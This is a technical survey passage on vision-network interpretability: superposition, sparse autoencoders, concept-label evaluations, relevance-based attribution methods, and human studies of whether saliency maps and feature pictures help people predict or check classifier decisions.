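The usual explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features directions that are not at right angles to each other (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

Suppose two units have to represent three features at one position in the image. Wheels have the direction (1, 0), dog faces (0, 1) and text (0.6, 0.8). Text activates both units, so the first unit responds to wheels and text, and the second to dog faces and text. A later layer can still separate the features by taking a weighted sum of the activations for each direction and ignoring any result below 0.9:

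| In the image | Activations | Sum for wheel | Sum for dog face | Sum for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dog face | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Text | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wheel and text | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Wheel and dog face | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The first four rows give the right answer. In the last row, the sum for text is the highest, although there is no text. The scheme works only if wheels and dog faces rarely occur in the same place, as Olah and colleagues noted for cars and dogs.

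If superposition is common, counting the single units that detect parts underestimates how many parts a layer represents, because a direction in the layer's activations can represent wheels even if no unit responds only to wheels. Net2Vec had found directions for concepts, but it needed photographs with those concepts outlined.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. Its input x is the list of all the units' activations at one position. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions:

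z = ReLU(W_e(x − b))

x̂ = W_d z + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant list, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W_e, W_d and b to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, so only a few are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps the K largest numbers in z and sets the others to zero.

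In the toy layer, the activations for text are (0.6, 0.8). A text feature with a value of 1 reconstructs them exactly. A wheel feature of 0.6 and a dog-face feature of 0.8 would too, but those values add up to 1.4, so the penalty is lower for the correct description. The penalty can also be lower for a wrong description. When a wheel and a dog face appear together, the correct feature values add up to 2, but a text feature of 1.25 and a wheel feature of 0.25 reconstruct the same activations with a total of only 1.5. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network stores information, and a good sparse reconstruction doesn't prove that the features match anything people recognise.

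### Sparse features in convolutional networks

Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, which earlier researchers had studied closely. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Gorton trained each one on five billion lists of activations and oversampled strong activations because most positions show only background.

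InceptionV1 had known units that each responded to curves of one orientation, but some orientations had no unit. Gorton fed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and sizes, and found sparse features that closely matched the known units and others that filled several gaps. One InceptionV1 unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly left over from an incomplete split.

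Gorton looked at examples from ten levels of activation, not just the strongest, so the feature labels are better supported than those based on the early nine-image displays. But Gorton chose which features to present and didn't try to show systematically that they are typical. The features are curves, boundaries and brightness gradients, which are too simple to count as object parts.

To find parts, we need to look at deeper layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the one with the car unit. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as inputs and kept 32 active at a time. The features included animal body parts, animals facing left or right, and the fur and legs of particular kinds of dog. Bozoukov also traced a path from two features for animals facing left and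 right, through one feature in the next layer, to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in the layer after that. The middle feature's label is uncertain because Bozoukov describes it once as animal faces and once as animals near the bottom of the picture. The study did not compare any of these features with annotated parts.

A newer convolutional network gave similar results. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt to distinguish 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on its last convolutional stage. Several features were mostly active on parts, such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, but few corresponded cleanly to a single part. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and only on Boeing 737s, whereas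 a strict part detector would respond to landing gear on any aircraft.

Sharma chose eight features for closer study because they were varied and easy to interpret, so they don't show what share of all 8,192 features match an object part. In separate tests, Sharma blurred the image patches where these features were most active and set the features to zero. The results suggested that the evidence for a class was often spread over several regions and features.

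### Most later work is on transformers

Recent studies of sparse features in images mostly use vision transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into a grid of patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. This list corresponds to the activations of all units at one position in a convolutional layer, so the autoencoder works the same way on both.

The findings carry over less well to convolutional networks. In a transformer, self-attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer onwards, while a convolutional unit can draw only on its receptive field. The transformers in these studies were also often trained with captions or on unlabelled photographs, and earlier results suggest that the training task affects which parts a network learns. The three tests below can therefore show whether sparse autoencoders tend to find concepts that people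 recognise, but not how many part detectors a ResNet-50 has.

### Matching features to bird parts and objects

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used two collections of labelled photographs. One has 312 labels for birds, most of which describe a part, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. The other has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on vectors from two transformers: CLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2, which learned without labels. They used one vector for each whole picture.

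A feature counts as present if its activation is above zero. The F1 score measures how well it matches a label, combining precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Because several features may share one concept, Klotz and colleagues also built combinations of up to three. They pick the best feature, set aside the labelled pictures it covers, and pick the next feature for the rest. For example, if pictures 1 to 4 show a striped breast, feature A is active for pictures 1 and 2, and feature B is active for pictures 3, 4 and 5, then A alone scores 0.67 and B alone 0.57. Together they cover all four pictures but wrongly include picture 5, which gives a score of 0.89.

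Combinations of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. A large dictionary can match labels by luck because it offers more candidates, and even untrained autoencoders scored higher as they grew. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The trained autoencoders still did better, but they scored well below a simple classifier trained on the labels, so the sparse features recovered only some of the transformer's information about bird parts.

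A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. The top four pictures for the best "sports ball" feature all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one object. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed one. If "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and "plain" features switch off in 30%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, out of a maximum of 2.

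Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's bird data, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Moderate sizes gave the best compromise. The edits also switched on or off some matches for attributes they were not meant to change, on average 21% of them in the bird pictures and 12% in the scenes. Imperfect editing may explain some of this.

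The bird labels show why a match between features and a part should be interpreted carefully. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest pictures showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features had captured the colour but not the part. For a cone-shaped bill, all four pictures matched the label.

Klotz and colleagues also ran a version of the randomisation test previously used on saliency maps, comparing scores for trained autoencoders, untrained autoencoders and random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower in both controls, and the editing score fell to almost zero. Of the established measures they tried, one hardly changed, one failed only on the birds, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

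### Do the usual measures agree?

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each list of activations is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, and each direction stands for something people understand. Researchers often check the first half of this claim by measuring sparsity and the angles between directions, but assume the second half. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether sparse, nearly perpendicular directions also stand for things people understand, using all 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, three transformers and three collections of photographs.

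Their measure of interpretability works as follows:

1. Cut each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and have a program describe every square in words.
2. Give a language model the descriptions from five pictures that activate a feature strongly, along with the activations, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model that answer and the descriptions from ten new pictures, five of them random, and ask it to predict the activations.
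4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Three pairs of the seven measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and only one of those correlations fit the hypothesis. Sparser autoencoders tended to have directions that were closer together, although under the hypothesis features should be sparse and their directions nearly perpendicular.

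A low score doesn't always mean a feature is hard to understand. The descriptions may leave out what matters, and a square from a 4 × 4 grid is large compared with a bird's eye. Shuffling the descriptions reduced the score to about zero, so the score does depend on the content of the pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues also asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features, "branches" and "water". The people's scores and the model's correlated at 0.62 across 14 pictures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, which is encouraging but imprecise. The experiment is also a weak test of sparsity for one of the three kinds of autoencoder, because about half its features were active.

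### Features with holes in them

A standard sparse autoencoder handles each patch separately, so shuffling the patches of a photograph would not change the training loss. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this assumption of independence breaks concepts into pieces. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, but the loss does not favour one feature that covers the whole object over several that cover scattered bits of it.

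Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch as the sum of a smooth part, which it predicts from neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small things. For the smooth part, the loss includes the squared difference between the feature values of neighbouring patches. If a wheel covers four patches in a row, a feature with values 1, 1, 1, 1 across them adds nothing, while one with values 1, 0, 1, 0 adds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

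Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 with ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label. For each class they took the feature whose active patches best matched the labelled region, and divided its F1 score by that of a classifier trained on the labels. Both figures in this table are percentages, averaged over five training runs:

| Kind of autoencoder | Match with labels, standard | Match with labels, spatial | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, spatial |
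|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |

The match with the labels improved for every kind, but the reconstruction became worse. The same trade-off appeared with more active features per patch. When the number rose from 8 to 256, the variance explained by a standard TopK autoencoder rose from 61% to 91%, but its match with the labels fell from 58% to 48%. This is consistent with Chiaburu and colleagues' view that a good reconstruction is a poor guide to interpretability.

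The neighbour terms in the loss account for much of the gain. In a simpler version of Spatial-SAE, adding them raised the match in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the independence assumption does harm. A language model also rated the spatial features as clearer and more consistent, but no people rated them.

The labels in this test are mostly whole objects and regions, such as cars, walls and sky, which suit a preference for smooth maps. Small parts may benefit less, because the reconstruction lost mostly fine spatial detail, and an eye may fill only one patch. The researchers also computed each match only over photographs that contain the class, so a car feature's score doesn't drop if the feature is also active in photographs without cars. Similarly, the PASCAL-Part test did not count a unit's activity outside the object as a false alarm.

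All three tests mainly compare sparse autoencoders with each other, with untrained ones or with classifiers trained on labels, so they don't establish that sparse features match concepts better than the transformer's units do. Chiaburu and colleagues call the earlier evidence on that question inconclusive, and the studies they cite in favour of sparse features concern language and protein models. A fair comparison would score units and sparse features on the same labels and correct for the larger number of sparse features, since having more features to choose from raises the score even when the autoencoder is untrained.

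### Attributing a decision to features

Once researchers have a set of features, they can ask how much each one contributed to a decision and where in the picture its evidence came from. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues applied to the woodpecker and the three faces, addresses both questions by adding a step to LRP. It propagates relevance from the logit down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero, and then continues to the pixels, producing a map for that unit. The maps for all the units in that layer add up to the ordinary LRP map, because each step of LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions.

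Suppose the logit for "car" is 10 and a layer has three features that matter:

| Feature | Tyre | Door | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round outline | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dark rubber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat panel | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary pixel map | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The pixel map shows that the tyre mattered most. The rows above it show that the tyre mattered mainly for its shape and only slightly for its material. In another network, the first two features might contribute 1 and 5 at the tyre, and the pixel map would look the same there.

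A polysemantic unit will still get a misleading name. The LRP rules that made maps for "cat" and "dog" converge could also make the maps for two different units converge, if enough layers lie below those units.

CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, analyzes directions that can combine several units, rather than single units. It cuts photographs of one class into crops, records a layer's activations for each crop in a table, and finds two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to the original. One of the smaller tables contains a few directions, and the other gives the amount of each direction in each crop. CRAFT then varies those amounts to measure how strongly each direction affects the class score, and traces the directions back to the pixels. If a direction seems to mix several things, the user can repeat the procedure in an earlier layer.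 The directions are specific to one class, unlike those from a sparse autoencoder trained on many classes.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, combine maps and features in one framework for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and vision transformers. They take the activations of all units at one position and calculate how much each position in the layer below contributed. For convolutional networks, the share of a contribution c in the list of activations v is c · v divided by ‖v‖². For example, if two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the activations are (3, 4) and the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The map for (3, 4) is then 0.36 times the first position's map plus 0.64 times the second's. Those maps are calculated the same way from the layer below them, down to the pixels.

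Each list of activations therefore comes with a map of the pixels that contributed to it. Kim and colleagues use clustering or sparse autoencoders to find recurring directions among these lists, and use the maps to interpret each direction. They also estimate how strongly each feature in one layer affects the features in a later one, which produces a diagram of routes through the network. They report that the framework is more faithful and robust than the methods they compared it with. They argue that concept relevance propagation gives a more fragmented picture because its results always depend on a particular class score.

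The last step, from features to a class, uses weights like those in Grad-CAM and subtracts the average over all classes. This removes evidence that supports every class equally, including any function added to all the logits.

### Where a feature activates and what causes it

People usually name a sparse feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, showed that this can be misleading. In one picture, a CLIP feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but an attribution method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

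Han and colleagues compared the two ways of finding the evidence with insertion tests that measured the feature's activation instead of a class score. The activation returned faster when they restored the patches with the highest attribution first than when they began with those where the feature had been most active. Attribution's advantage was small for features whose active patches already showed their meaning. Among the attribution methods, a version of LRP for transformers did better than integrated gradients, SHAP and the plain gradient.

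They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose active patches didn't match their causes were rare before the ninth layer and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

A feature can be active in one part of an image because of evidence in another, which affects how we read the tests against labels. Mencattini and colleagues compare the patches where a feature is active with an outlined region. Their test would fail a feature that depends on a wheel but is active on the road beside it, and would pass one that is active on the wheel because of the rest of the car. Klotz and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the pictures to change the evidence and recording whether the feature's activation changes.

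In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits how far a feature's activation can be from the part of the image that caused it, so where a feature activates is a better guide to its cause than in a transformer. It still doesn't prove where the cause is in deep layers, because the receptive field there can cover the whole image.

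## 2021–2026: what people learn from maps and feature pictures

Saliency maps and pictures of features are meant for people, but most of the tests so far compared them with networks, labels or planted cues. Since 2021, several groups have instead given people tasks with right answers and measured whether the pictures helped, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Can people tell when the network is wrong?

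Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge the answers of a ResNet-34. Each person saw 30 photographs with the network's top label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. The control group saw nothing else. Three other groups also saw a heatmap, made by Grad-CAM, by a mask-learning method, or by a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. A fifth group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose activations were closest to those of the photograph being judged. About half of the people worked with ImageNet's everyday classes and the rest with 120 dog breeds.

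| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and the map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. On the dogs, people shown the learned masks or the similar photographs did significantly worse than the control group, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the picture slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%, more than any group did on the dogs, although the participants didn't know the proportions.

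Networks are usually right, so the researchers also estimated accuracy for ImageNet's ordinary mix of right and wrong labels. Estimated accuracy was 84.8% for the control group and at best 88.8% with a heatmap. Much of this gain seems to come from people agreeing with the network more often. On the easiest photographs, which make up about three-quarters of the mix, people with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0% of the right labels, compared with 92.2% in the control group. But they rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones, 77.6% compared with 78.6%.

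In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found a similar readiness to agree in 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing birds. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers compared the results with guessing because a control group without names or explanations would have had no basis for judging.

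They also tested ProtoPNet, a network designed to reason with parts. For each of 200 bird species, it learns ten small patches of training photographs to serve as typical pieces of that species. For a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each patch and predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. People accepted 73.2% of its right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones.

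In a harder task, people saw four candidate predictions, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's top prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, so the maps did little to help them correct the network's mistakes. The ProtoPNet test included only correct predictions, and people succeeded 54.5% of the time.

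People had trouble identifying the predictions even of BagNet, which predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence. They only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps, but they did so 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

ProtoPNet's similarity scores did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of how alike the patches and regions were, so a patch that the network matches to a bird's wing may not look like a match to a person. But *HIVE* may have understated what such networks offer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, hid the activation values, and grouped the patches by class, although many of these networks don't use them that way.

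A larger experiment had an even weaker result. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (*See What I Mean?*, 2025) showed 455 people maps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME and asked whether the network's predictions were correct. The participants were right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. Over half described their experience with explanation methods as intermediate or advanced. Changing the maps' colours did not significantly affect accuracy.

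### Can people learn the network's rule?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs, shown without maps so that nobody could read the answers off them. One group studied the photographs without maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in each picture, computed without the network, which tested whether any coloured map would help.

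The study recruited 1,150 people and gave them three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, the network used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, it classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions, with about 30 people in each group.

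| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Covering parts of the image | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

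Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, and every real map helped with the leaves. On ImageNet, no method beat having no map by more than 0.1 points, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average. The uninformative map lowered accuracy by about 3 points for the huskies and 4 for ImageNet. In the last ImageNet session, people who had studied this map scored 48.5%, compared with 58.8% for those without maps. The groups were small, so these losses could be due to chance, but the gain for huskies is too large to be explained by having a colourful picture to look at.

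The husky task suits saliency maps because knowing where the evidence is reveals the rule. Someone who sees the snow highlighted in picture after picture can work out that the animal doesn't matter. On ImageNet, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, the map usually marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so the marked location does little to explain the mistake. Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which includes this line of work, proposes two explanations for the failures. Networks may reason too differently from people, or the maps may leave out too much, because they mark where the evidence is but not what the network found there. The three age estimates whose maps were all bright around the eyes fit the second explanation.

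Automatic scores were poor at predicting which maps would help people. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they tried predicted usefulness, while measures of how complex a map looks predicted failures somewhat better. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation above 0.22 between people's accuracy and three measures of how well a map locates the object. Deletion scores and similar tests can still measure faithfulness, but a good score doesn't mean people will learn anything from the map.

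### Asking people what they think of the maps

Many studies measure only whether people find a map convincing. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from three versions of the same networks. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, and the third added a step that smooths the activation maps. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

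| Network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about 10 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. The other two networks withstand deliberate attacks far better, but a student couldn't learn that from a gradient map. The study shows that people prefer cleaner maps, but not that they understood the networks better, because no question had a right answer. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", which is a comment on the photograph as much as on the network.

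*HIVE* measured preference and performance in the same people. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to choose it. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. So people were willing to give up accuracy for explanations that had done little to help them recognise errors. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their results.

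### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced a test of whether people could predict a unit's response to new photographs. The earlier task of labelling AlexNet's units hadn't checked whether annotators' labels predicted this. Participants saw some pictures that activated a unit strongly and some that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They did better when the examples were natural photographs than when they were synthetic images optimised for the unit.

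In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine vision models, testing 80 units from each. They concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

These figures are hard to compare because people can pass the test by elimination. If the weak examples include corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

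In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated a unit, then replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 51.3% to 55.9%).

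If we subtract these figures from the original scores, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its control and ViT-B/32 is about 26.4 points above, so the order reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve, with 40 points available above its control compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. As shares of the available points, the gains are nearly equal, at 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32. The original 3-point gap is therefore no evidence that ResNet-50's units are easier to understand, and the control doesn't establish that ViT-B/32's are easier.

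The control also does not show how much elimination contributed to the advantage of natural photographs in the 2021 test. People may find it easier to rule something out from a photograph of corn than from a synthetic pattern.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and RISE heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one test, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. Neither test asked them to choose between two photographs. The analysis covers about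 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

The click score depends on how the heatmap value at the clicked pixel ranks among all the pixels. A click on the lowest value scores 0, a click on the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose the average value is higher than 70% of the pixels. A click on a pixel that is higher than 85% of them is halfway from the average to the top, so it scores 0.75. A click on a pixel that is higher than 35% of them is halfway from the average to the bottom, so it scores 0.25.

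The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average only 0.40 in this example, because 70% of them would land below the average. This figure is usually lower for more concentrated heatmaps, so the scoring rule slightly disadvantages features that are active in a small area. Participants may also have simply clicked on the main object. A control group shown uninformative examples, as in the older test, would have shown how well that strategy scores.

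Each description is scored in two ways. The first score uses CLIP to measure how well the description matches the active regions of the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. The second measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the median for each of six transformers, of which ViT-S is the smallest. Click scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Clicks, scored with RISE | Clicks, scored with HSIC | Match with photographs | Agreement between people | Confidence (1–5) |
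|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than the four newer models of similar size on both tests. The researchers scored every click against a RISE heatmap, which might itself be wrong, so they scored the same clicks again with HSIC, another method that alters the image and measures the model's response. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which is not significant with only six models (p = 0.11). ViT-B's first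 place is therefore better supported than the rest of the ranking.

The choice of autoencoder mattered less. A second autoencoder, trained for each model from a different random start, contained close matches for between 50% and 84% of the original features. Counting only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points.

Participants' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Across the six models, it correlated at 0.34 with the match to the photographs and at 0.30 with agreement between people. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model came last for clicks and agreement. People may therefore misidentify a feature even when they find it easy to name.

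None of the correlations between interpretability and performance on tasks such as ImageNet classification was significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to support that. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the click scores was −0.48, which could reflect a real trade-off or chance.

### Features that are active in a small area

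What did go with higher scores was how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. The researchers measured this with

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels and xᵢ is the heatmap value at each one. With four pixels, the values (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0. Averaged over each model's features, H had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with the match to the photographs and 0.82 with the agreement between people.

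The explanation is plausible. People can name what the examples show if a feature is active only on a bird's beak, but if it is active across half the picture, they have to guess what the beak, the branch and the sky have in common. However, the first two correlations may partly come from the method, because H, the click scores and the regions used to judge the descriptions all came from RISE heatmaps. The agreement between people is better evidence, since the researchers calculated it from the words alone.

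A feature can have concentrated activity without being a part detector. A small patch of fur would also produce concentrated activity. The formula doesn't measure whether active pixels are next to each other, so it gives the same value for (1, 1, 0, 0) as for (1, 0, 0, 1). Comparing the two DINO models suggests that training can make features easier to locate. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encouraged local features, scored 79.6 for clicks, compared with 71.0 for DINOv2. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the training caused the improvement.
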